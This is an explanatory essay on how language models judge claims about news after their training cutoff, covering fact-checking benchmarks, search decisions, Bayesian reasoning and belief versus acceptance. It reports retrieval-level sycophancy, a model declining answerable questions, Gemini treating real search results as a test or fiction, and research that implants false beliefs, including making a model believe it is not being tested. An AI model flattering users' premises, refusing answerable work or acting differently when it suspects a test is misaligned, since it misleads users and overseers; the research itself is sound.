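Suppose that 10 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones on some subject appeal to fear. An appeal to fear then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.2. But almost any accurate report of a military raid is alarming, so for claims about raids the multiplier is close to 1 and an alarming tone is almost no evidence either way. Judging by style is therefore most likely to go wrong on major breaking news, which is also the news people are most likely to ask about after a model's cutoff.

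### What happens if the model has to choose?

Some tests don't allow a model to suspend judgement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) tested five systems in May 2026 on 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform that Jordanov runs. Three of the systems had no search tool. All five had to classify each claim, as of a stated date, as "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", with no explanation. On 21 percent of the claims, at least one system answered "True" and at least one answered "False".

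The published examples include several claims about recent events:

| Claim | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with search | Sonar Pro (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone nominated Volodymyr Zelensky for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize. | False | Mostly True | False | True | True |
| Trump said that an attack on Iran was postponed at the request of Gulf allies. | False | Mostly True | False | True | True |
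| The company SIGMAS raised $1 million in a first funding round in 2026. | False | Misleading | False | True | True |

These three claims are among the twenty with the widest disagreement, so they can't show how often such splits occur. Jordanov also had no human verdicts to compare the answers with. Still, Gemini 3 Pro changed from "False" to "True" on all three when it could search, so its first answers evidently weren't based on solid knowledge that the claims were false. In Zelensky's case, general knowledge should have pushed it toward "True", because any member of a national parliament can nominate someone for the prize, which makes the nomination of a famous wartime president very likely.

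Claude Opus 4.7's answers are odd in a different way. It rated the claim that somebody had nominated Zelensky "Mostly True", although such a claim can only be true or false. The label may have been the nearest available one to "probably". Opus used the two middle labels for 45 percent of all claims, while Gemini 3 Pro without search used them for only 6 percent.

Jordanov discussed the study, under the name kostaj, in the Hacker News forum thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. Simon Willison picked out the claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on May 18, 2026. The verdicts on it were split between true and false. Willison pointed out that the only correct answer for a model without search was that it could not verify the claim, and that the test did not offer this answer. An early version of the test had included "Abstain", which some models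 used heavily. Jordanov removed it because it seemed to let them avoid hard questions.

The Moscow claim also depended on a single day. Semafor had reported Ukraine's biggest drone attack on the city in more than a year on May 17. The platform's page for the claim, Lenz's *Ukraine carried out a drone attack on Moscow, Russia on July 12* (2026), which now has a later date, includes the caveat that earlier attacks are not evidence of an attack on the claimed day. That is slightly too strong. If drones reached Moscow on one day in five, the probability for a day chosen at random would be 0.2, far higher than in peacetime. But knowledge of the war up to the cutoff could not bring the probability for one particular day close to 0 or 1.

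*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) repeated the comparison with search for all five models, and splits between "True" and "False" fell to 3 percent. It also used different claims and models, defined its labels, and asked for reasoning before the verdict, so search may explain only part of the drop.

### Deny, suspend judgement or defer to the user?

A model that can't check a claim could deny it, suspend judgement, or defer to the user and treat it as true. The best policy depends mostly on what share of the claims it receives are true.

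Suppose that denying a claim means giving it a probability of 0, suspending judgement means giving it 0.5 and deferring means giving it 1. If a share q of the claims is true, the Brier score (the average squared error) is q for denying, 0.25 for suspending judgement and 1 − q for deferring. Giving every claim the probability q has an error of q(1 − q).

Two figures suggest how much q can vary. In the sample of questions that Wang and colleagues read, about 87 percent had no false premise. Among the fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues analysed, only about 5 percent of those with a clear rating were true, because fact-checkers concentrate on suspicious claims. Neither sample consists only of post-cutoff claims, so the results are rough illustrations (lower is better):

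| Source of the claims | Deny | Suspend judgement | Defer | Use the share q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (q = 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Claims that fact-checkers chose (q = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Denying claims works well for a program that screens suspicious posts and very badly for an assistant that answers ordinary questions. Deferring works well for the assistant but badly for the screening program. On January 3, a model that deferred would have been right about Maduro's capture and wrong about the photographs. Suspending judgement is never the best policy in the table, but it avoids the worst errors, which matters because a model often can't tell where a claim came from. A model that can estimate the probability of each claim should do better than one that follows a fixed policy.

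The Brier score also leaves out some of the harm a denial can do. CJR argues that confident, incorrect replies like Perplexity's may persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. A denial, unlike "I can't confirm that", could therefore give someone who had read an accurate news report a reason to distrust the newspaper.

Deferring is safer if the model makes clear that the information came from the user. Sutradhar and Roger found that models tend to do this with events after their cutoff. They trained models to treat any statement placed in a special tag in the system prompt as their own knowledge, and counted it as a failure if a model cited the prompt as its source. The method often worked almost as well as training a model directly on the false fact, but facts dated after the cutoff were the exception in every evaluation. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no prior knowledge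 of such events, so it attributes the fact to the text it was given. They wanted to remove this behaviour, but it would be right in an ordinary conversation.

All of this assumes that the model can identify a claim as post-cutoff. If it deferred to users on every claim it had no record of, anyone could persuade it that Norminsk is a city. The entity-recognition signals in its activations don't solve the problem, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the features for unknown names also responded to songs released after the cutoff. Even a perfect internal signal for "after the cutoff" would not reveal which claims are true, because it would respond to both the correct September release date for Claude Fable 5.1 and the incorrect October one.

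A model can often help with a question about an event it can't confirm. WIRED asked why the United States had captured Maduro. A model could have replied that it couldn't confirm the capture because its training data ended in September 2024, but that the 2020 drug charges would be one likely reason if the report was correct. That reply would have been accurate whether or not the raid had taken place.

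## What changes when the model can search?

A model that can search can look up a claim about events after its training cutoff instead of only judging how plausible it is. For example, if it finds Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1, it can confirm the September release date and reject the October one. It can fail at deciding to search, wording a query, choosing among the results, reading them correctly or letting them change its verdict.

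Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search helps with news that was usually less than a day old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned details from the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Six chatbots, all with training cutoffs before the test began, answered the questions.

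With search, overall accuracy ranged from 69 percent for the old GPT-4o mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers repeated the questions about the United States and Canada with search switched off. The five stronger chatbots scored 89 to 97 percent on these questions with search and 51 to 61 percent without it. Grok 4's errors rose from about one a day to twelve, out of 25 questions.

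A score of 51 to 61 percent overstates how much of the news the chatbots knew without searching, because guessing would get 20 percent right and general knowledge of the people and places involved would rule out some of the options. Multiple choice also inflates the results with search. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent.

### Deciding to search

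On January 5, 2026, two days after ChatGPT had denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it WIRED's question again. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. In their analysis, published by CJR, the researchers argue that a training cutoff alone can't explain both replies, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. They instead blame how ChatGPT decides whether to search, and call this a "product defect" in a service that OpenAI advertises as searching when a question requires it.

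WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff. Marcus also thinks nobody should be surprised by such errors. He says language models on their own are stuck at the time of their training and have no stable picture of the world that they can revise. Developers have added everything else, he says, and those additions vary in reliability.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Marcus explains why a model that doesn't search will be wrong about the news, while the Tow Center asks why a product that could search did not. The Tow Center is right that the cutoff alone can't explain the change, since accurate reports were already online when WIRED asked. But the analysis also claims that ChatGPT's decisions are inconsistent, and repeating the question once can't show that. Marcus found that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem within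 hours, so ChatGPT may have been consistently wrong before the fix and consistently right after it. Asking the question fifty times on the first morning would have helped settle this.

The decision to search may also lie partly outside the language model. According to CJR, chatbots rely on automated routing systems to decide when to use extra tools, and the companies don't disclose how those systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and had therefore used fewer computing resources on it. If so, Perplexity's failure to find the news is weak evidence of whether its model treated Maduro's capture as implausible.

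Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested what triggers a search. They used 200 questions about facts from news articles of November 17 and 18, 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions were about common knowledge. About 58 percent of the news questions contained a cue that they concerned recent events, such as a year or the word "latest". The models searched for the following shares of questions:

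| Model | News, with a time cue | News, no time cue | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at telling the two types of question apart, though they relied partly on wording. The question about Maduro, as worded in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, contained no date or word such as "recent", so it was the type of question for which these models were less likely to search.

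Mistral Small often declined to answer news questions even though it could have searched. It responded to 152 of them without searching, and for 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe the refusals as consistent with the model noticing a gap in its knowledge but not acting on it.

The comparison between models is not entirely fair, however. The researchers told Mistral Small to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know. Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. They also could not reliably measure two other models' decisions, and some of the questions were faulty.

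### When a claim seems too absurd to check

A model that is sure a claim is absurd has little reason to check it, and this can trap it in a mistake. Suppose that a model gives a claim the probability p and expects a search to settle the matter. If the claim is true, the model's squared error without a search is (1 − p)², and if it is false, the error is p². By the model's own estimate, the average error that a search would remove is

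p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| p | Gain the model expects from searching | Actual gain if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

If the time and money for a search are worth 0.01 on this scale, the model will check the claims in the top two rows but not the one in the bottom row. If that claim is true, the model makes almost the largest possible error and doesn't run the search that could reveal it.

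This policy is sensible only when the model's probabilities are right. A model might give Maduro's capture a probability of 0.001 because the United States rarely seizes foreign leaders, but that estimate leaves out how much may have happened since the model's cutoff and the fact that somebody is asking about the event. A better rule would be to search whenever an event after the cutoff could have made the claim true. The model would then search when asked about the capture of a president, however unlikely the capture seems, but not when asked how many eggs tigers lay.

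The trap is so far an untested argument. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not vary how plausible the events in their questions were. Researchers could test it by asking models about equally recent events, some ordinary and some bizarre, and comparing how often the models search. The chatbots' denials of Maduro's capture fit the argument, but the routing systems could also explain them.

Searching for everything would avoid the trap, but besides taking time and money, it can make models more likely to answer questions that rest on false premises. The question about tigers' eggs comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. But on questions with false premises, it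 reduced how often models correctly withheld a direct answer, from 69.6 to 60.7 percent.

Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83.4 to 33.7 percent. Without it, the average falls only from 67.8 to 64.1 percent, and two of the other eight models improved. The harm to stronger models therefore looks modest.

A preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) suggests that extra information from search can also make a good estimate worse. When four models estimated quantities on subjects such as health and personality, search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet by 140 percent and that of Gemini Pro by 77 percent. The paper suggests that search disrupts models that already know a subject well. The evidence is weak because there were only 25 questions per subject.

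### Wording the query and choosing sources

A chatbot builds its search query from the user's question, so a mistake in the question can end up in the query. In one deliberately faulty question, Suzgun and colleagues stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, was the one who had died. GPT-5 gave the birth name as Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and cited two pages about the son.

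That answer is true of the son, and accurate pages about him would support it. A search for his birth name would not necessarily reveal that he was alive, whereas a search for news of the death would have led the model to the father. Suzgun and colleagues call this general pattern sycophancy at the retrieval level, in which the chatbot accepts the user's version of events and then looks for information that fits it. They infer this from the replies because they can't inspect the companies' search systems.

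Poor search results were the main source of errors even when the questions were sound. Three language models classified the 1,497 errors that the six chatbots made on the ordinary news questions:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a relevant source that gave different details | 32.7% |
| Found the information but gave the answer in the wrong form | 9.2% |
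| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 3.3% |

The top two rows, both about retrieval, make up 71.5 percent of the errors. The exact shares are uncertain because all three models agreed on only 54.5 percent of the cases.

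In a typical error from the second row, a Hindi BBC article said that 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 found another source and answered 10 percent. Average accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other services. When the chatbots answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. However, the researchers sent all questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

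Some of these apparent errors are disagreements between sources. One question was how many viewers the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged. Grok 4 found figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million". The researchers marked this wrong because the BBC had written "about six million".

The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so using it as the answer key also favours any chatbot that can read it. Grok 4 attributed 28.5 percent of its answers to BBC articles, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited one.

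### Reading the results and revising the verdict

Chatbots rarely misread the right source, but they sometimes choose badly between conflicting reports. When asked about the budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two reports of less than 5 million dollars per episode and one of about 3.6 million. Claude chose the lower figure because it seemed the most specific, and took it to be in Canadian dollars. According to the BBC, the budget was less than 5 million Canadian dollars, which is 3.6 million US dollars.

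In 123 of the errors, the chatbot overrode what it had found. Gemini 3 Pro did this most often, in 21.2 percent of its errors, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the others. Suzgun and colleagues say that in these cases the chatbot works out what must have happened instead of reporting what its source says.

An answer from Gemini 3 Pro shows how such reasoning can go wrong. After a school shooting in British Columbia, a town councillor waited for news of his wife, and the question was when he learned that she was safe. Gemini had found that the shooting began at 13:20 and that the lockdown lasted more than two hours, so it answered 15:30. This was plausible, but Gemini had no information about when he got the news, and he had heard nothing until after 17:00.

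A model shouldn't believe everything it finds, because search results can be wrong. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.1 percent that the United States has captured Maduro, and it is 100 times as likely to find a report of his capture if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the odds to about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9 percent. A second, independent report raises them to about 10 to 1, or 91 percent.

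A model could therefore reasonably hesitate to believe one report of something extraordinary, but not several independent ones. It would have to check that the reports are independent, because news sites often copy one another. Some models go much further and dismiss genuine search results as fiction.

### False premises in questions about the news

Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether chatbots with search would catch false premises. They changed one detail in each of 100 questions about news from the United States and Canada, and added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions from the same days but 19 to 70 percent on these. The researchers separately counted how often a chatbot explicitly flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

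| Chatbot | Detected the false premise | Chose the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok 4 detected fewer false premises than Claude 4.5 Sonnet but gave the expected answer much more often. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's advantage in answers to its search, which often found the right information even when Grok had not detected that the question was misleading. Claude often detected the problem but then failed to find the right answer or chose a wrong option.

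The scoring suggests a somewhat different explanation. The expected answer to these questions was the sixth option, so a chatbot got no credit for identifying the true facts and choosing the option that matched them. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The real figure was 53 percent, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that chose 53 percent and explained where the figure came from would have detected the false premise and helped the user, but the test would have marked it wrong.

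A chatbot can pass this test without noticing the false premise, or notice it and still fail. Claude detected 78 false premises but chose the expected option only 46 times, so in at least 32 cases it detected the problem and chose something else. In some of those cases, it may have been trying to answer the question the user probably meant to ask. Grok chose the expected option in at least 11 cases without flagging anything. It may have looked for a figure from the Heritage Foundation, found none and concluded that it had too little information.

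GPT-5's result is harder to excuse because it did badly on both measures. It accepted the false premise in 64 percent of the questions, even though it could search for the event each question described. The test still exaggerates the danger for ordinary users, because every question contained a mistake chosen to mislead.

### Does better evidence solve the problem?

If most errors come from retrieval, a model with the right documents should do much better. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating of each claim, on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they did not have enough information.

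The researchers measured success with the macro F1 score. For each rating, let P be the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and R the share of the claims with that rating that the model identified. The score for the rating is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect model would score 1.

Without search, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models designed to reason at length did little better. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, but the effect differed sharply between companies. Search raised GPT-4o's score from about 0.27 to 0.77, while two Gemini models did worse with search than without it. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may hardly have used the search results.

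In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, researchers also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. This raised scores by 233 percent on average. The best combination scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its results make it appear, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The model received six summaries, which included the matching one in 98 percent of cases, so it often only had to find that summary and copy its rating.

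The result shows that models can read a document and adopt its conclusion, even about claims they would otherwise have rated differently. The study did not test breaking news, and its result has little bearing there because professional fact-checkers have usually not yet written about that morning's events.

### What does an empty search show?

A search that finds nothing is another argument from silence, so its strength depends on coverage. Here coverage is the probability that the search would have found a report if the claim were true:

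c = P(someone published it) × P(the search engine has indexed it) × P(the query finds it)

The coverage of an event in a model's training data is fixed, but its coverage on the web can change within minutes. With made-up values for c and a probability of 0.5 before the search, an empty result has these effects:

| Claim | Coverage c | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| A president was captured ten minutes ago | 0.05 | 0.49 |
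| A president was captured six hours ago | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A small town held a free concert last week | 0.3 | 0.41 |

If a model searches for news of a president's capture six hours after it supposedly happened and finds nothing, it has good grounds for denying the claim. Ten minutes after the supposed capture, it should say only that it can't find a report yet. A concert, however, may well have taken place even if no search ever finds it.

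Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, studied what GPT-4o does in this situation. They took 697 claims from made-up news stories that the model had written and established by hand that 165 were true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged each claim, with and without results from a Google search:

| Claims | Search results supplied? | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
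| True | No | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| True | Yes | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False | No | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| False | Yes | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Search made GPT-4o much better at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones. The model may have treated a lack of support in the search results as evidence that a claim was false. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, Yao and colleagues attribute 55 to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

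The search returned no results for 114 of the claims. GPT-4o declined to give a verdict on 40 of them and judged the other 74, getting 64 right and 10 wrong. Yao and colleagues think the prompt may have encouraged the model to guess. The prompt introduced the "related search snippets" and then showed an empty list, which could suggest that no evidence supports the claim and that the claim is therefore false.

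Getting 64 of 74 claims right is less impressive than it sounds because about three quarters of the claims in the study were false. A model that answered "false" whenever a search found nothing would do well on these claims without assessing whether anyone would have reported the event. It would do badly on claims about local events, which are often true but seldom reported.

A search can also return many pages without settling a claim, because people rarely publish the fact that something did not happen. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, only 13 to 22 percent of the documents found for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. When all the relevant evidence was of this kind, models correctly withheld an answer 89 to 99 percent of the time. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they did so only 16 to 20 percent of the time. Models can thus make good use of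 an explicit denial, but they seldom find one. (Norminsk is an exception, because a search for it could lead to the research that lists it as an invented name.)

An empty result may also mean that the search failed. If the tool is broken or the query contains a misspelled name, c is close to 0 and the result is no evidence against the claim. A model could check by rewording the query and searching for a related event that it knows the press covered. If the search for the related event also returns nothing, the tool is probably broken.

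## After searching, does the model believe the claim or only answer as if it were true?

A model that answers correctly after a search has used the search results, but it may have answered only as if they were true, as people do when they discuss the plot of a novel. A model that believed the results could give the same answer, so researchers have to look at what else the model does with the claim.

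### Gemini 3 and the current year

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, and the model replied that it was still 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it with fabricated material and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation.

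Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he did, Gemini checked the headlines, confirmed the date and apologised for doubting him. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reply, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now." The screenshots had already contained much the same information, and the main difference was that the new results came from the model's own tool rather than from the user.

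Jeff Kaufman, who uses several AI models at work, described a subtler case in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro was searching the web and nearly always reaching a reasonable answer. But the reasoning displayed with its answers often treated the search results as fiction:

| Kaufman's question | How the displayed reasoning described the results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | "alternate reality or satire" |
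| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about fictional future models |
| Did the vice president host *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | Simulated results, probably part of a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A fictional setting or a request for predictions |

Gemini correctly answered that Pete Hegseth leads the Department of War. When asked about the vice president, it planned to treat the data as "current reality" in its answer and to add a disclaimer only if necessary. The prompt gave the correct date, February 12, 2026, and in its reasoning Gemini counted even that as a sign of a test.

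A model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so these texts are weak evidence of what happened inside Gemini. But the problem seems to have been common, since it occurred with the first question Kaufman tried for the post.

### Belief and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished between believing a claim and accepting it, a distinction that fits Kaufman's example. Someone who believes a claim normally feels that it is true when they consider it, while someone who accepts a claim has a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not they feel it is true. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) gives the example of scientists who use Newtonian mechanics as an approximation without believing it.

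Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) uses "acceptance" more broadly, to mean treating a claim as true for any reason. The simplest reason is believing it. At a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains mineral water, but the drink doesn't matter, so Bob treats the description as true and learns something true about the man. A language model accepts a claim in this sense when it answers on the basis of the claim for the purpose at hand, whether or not it believes the claim.

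If the displayed reasoning is accurate, Gemini's plan to treat the data as "current reality" is a clear example of acceptance, because the model adopted a premise for one answer while describing it as probably false. With Karpathy, before the search, it did not accept the date even as a premise. He might have got further by asking it to suppose that the year was 2025.

Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, says that a person who believes something tends to say so when asked, feel that it is so, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, be surprised if it turns out false, and act accordingly. Acceptance usually comes with all of these except the feeling. Nobody knows of anything in a language model that corresponds to this feeling, though a reading from a truth probe is perhaps the nearest substitute. If Alston is right, tests of behaviour alone will have trouble distinguishing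 belief from acceptance.

Voluntary control is another way to distinguish belief from acceptance. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) explain that Cohen regards belief as mostly involuntary, whereas people can decide what to accept. In one of Alston's examples, a defensive captain in American football lines up the team on the premise that the next play will go up the middle, without being at all sure that it will. For a model, the closest equivalent to such a decision is an instruction. The model's attitude looks like acceptance if one sentence in the prompt makes it use a claim and another makes it stop, and more like belief if it keeps using the claim after being told to set it aside.

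Some AI researchers define belief entirely by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' definition, in which a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. By this definition, Gemini believed the search results if it would have named a different secretary had they named someone else. The definition is useful for deciding whether someone has deceived a system, but it can't distinguish a model that is convinced from one that only answers as if the claim were true.

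### How far should search results raise a probability?

Some distrust of search results is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference it makes. As before, p is the probability of a claim before the search, while c and f are now the probabilities of finding such reports if the claim is true and if it is false:

P(true | reports) = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

Suppose that a claim starts at 2 percent and that c is 95 percent. If the model thinks that such reports would appear for a false claim only 1 percent of the time, the result is

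0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098) ≈ 0.66

If the model puts f at 30 percent because somebody may have staged the results, it is

0.019 / (0.019 + 0.294) ≈ 0.06

The same reports make the claim probable in one case and leave it very unlikely in the other.

More reports don't help much if the model suspects that they all come from one staged source. An f of 30 percent could come from a 29 percent chance that the whole search is staged, in which case it always returns such reports, plus the original 1 percent error rate for a real search. The probability of the claim then can't rise above about 6.5 percent, however many reports the model finds, because a staged search could supply any number of them. A single report, though, raises the probability that the search is staged from 29 to about 94 percent. A suspicious model can therefore become more suspicious with every surprising headline, which may be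 part of what happened when Karpathy kept showing Gemini more evidence.

The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability before the search | After reports, if f = 1% | After reports, if f = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 6% |
| 50% | 99% | 76% |

Gemini should have given the date a very high probability from the start. Its training data ran through 2024, so 2024 was one of the least likely years for the conversation. A second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which the model in Kaufman's example treated as a sign of satire, was one of two likely outcomes of the 2024 election. Surprising news is also poor evidence of staging, because news from a year after a model's cutoff is likely to contain surprises whether or not the search results are real.

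Suspicion is more reasonable when someone had a reason to fake the evidence and could easily have done so. Almost anyone can fake a screenshot, so Gemini had better grounds for doubting Karpathy's images than for doubting its own search results. Researchers also plant false information to test models. One purpose of Sutradhar and Roger's work, for example, is to make a model believe it isn't being tested when it is. If staged material is common in a model's training and testing, a 30 percent suspicion could be accurate there but much too high in ordinary use.

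A model that suspects its search results were staged can still do well by answering as if they were real. If they are real, the user gets a correct answer, and if they were staged, an answer about a fictional vice president does little harm. The risk is greater when a model can send messages or change files, because a model that mistakes real events for a simulation might also assume its actions have no real consequences.

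The formula describes only how a model should revise a probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence, which should change nothing, lowered both their confidence and accuracy.

### Correct answers about invented news

A model can answer questions correctly from a set of documents even when nothing in the documents is true. For *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 series of ten news events each, with fictional people and companies, and write 1,800 articles about them. In one series, the blogger Selvia Renek questions how open the company Amber Glaze Delights is about its suppliers, and a #SourcingScandal campaign begins. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions from the articles or choose an option saying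 the question was unanswerable.

GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, answered a sample of 499 questions about news articles on a company and a scandal that don't exist. It got 88 percent right when the answer required combining two facts, and 84 percent when it required working out the time between two events. A model could get the same score whether it took the articles for real news or recognised them as fiction, so accuracy doesn't show which it did. Likewise, the high accuracy that chatbots reach on real news when they search doesn't show whether they believe it.

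A correct answer may not show that the model used the documents. When Glockner and colleagues removed the articles and offered four options, GPT-4 Turbo still got 53.6 percent of the two-fact questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They suspect that text written by one language model is easy for a similar model to predict.

GPT-4 Turbo also did badly on questions that subtly contradicted the articles. In the articles, Renek questioned whether a certification programme was robust enough, but one false-premise question asks what she questioned about its cost. The model chose "unanswerable" on such questions only 15 percent of the time. This result is not good evidence that the model lacked beliefs about the scandal. A reader with such beliefs might have noticed the mismatch, and a program that looks for the best-matching option can easily miss it, but people also miss such details,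 even in stories they believe.

### What does supplied text do to activations?

If answers can't settle the question, a model's activations might show whether supplied text changes what the model represents as true. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to write a reply supporting it and another refuting it. They then subtracted the activations just before the false reply from those just before the true one, which gave a "truth vector" for the statement. They did this once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, and compared the two vectors v₁ (with the passage) and v₀ (without it) in two ways:

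θ = arccos[ v₁·v₀ / (|v₁| |v₀|) ]

relative magnitude = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

The angle θ measures how far the passage turns the vector, and the relative magnitude measures how much the passage stretches it. If v₀ were (1, 0) and v₁ were (1, 1), θ would be 45 degrees and the relative magnitude would be 2.

In early layers the two vectors were almost perpendicular. They became more similar in the middle layers, where probes also classified statements best, but never pointed in exactly the same direction. By the last layer, adding a passage usually made the vector slightly longer, with average relative magnitudes from 0.85 to 1.34.

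Passages that contradicted what the models had learned had a larger effect than passages that agreed with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a contradictory passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. In three of the four models, the angle for contradictory passages grew again in the later layers, where Adarsh and colleagues suggest the model may still be processing the conflict.

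However, a large angle could mean either that the model now represents the passage as true or that it registers a conflict between the passage and what it has learned. The instructions also told the models which side to argue, so the vector partly reflects the difference between supporting and refuting. Changes in the vectors were not consistently related to changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". The study shows that supplied text affects more than the wording of the reply, but it doesn't show that the model comes to believe the text.

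### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied belief more directly by giving models false facts and testing how deeply they held them. They compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts that made each false fact as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
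- **Direct editing.** A program changed the weights associated with particular statements.
- **Fine-tuning on synthetic documents.** The researchers trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The facts ranged from events after the model's cutoff to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One intermediate example was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Direct editing worked badly throughout. The other two methods compare as follows, leaving aside the most absurd facts, for which both often failed:

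| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact implanted by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect use, such as writing code for a smart oven | Model uses it | Model uses it |
| Instruction to answer from common sense and first principles | Model often drops it | Model mostly keeps it |
| Four-turn debate against another model | Model often drops it | Model mostly keeps it |
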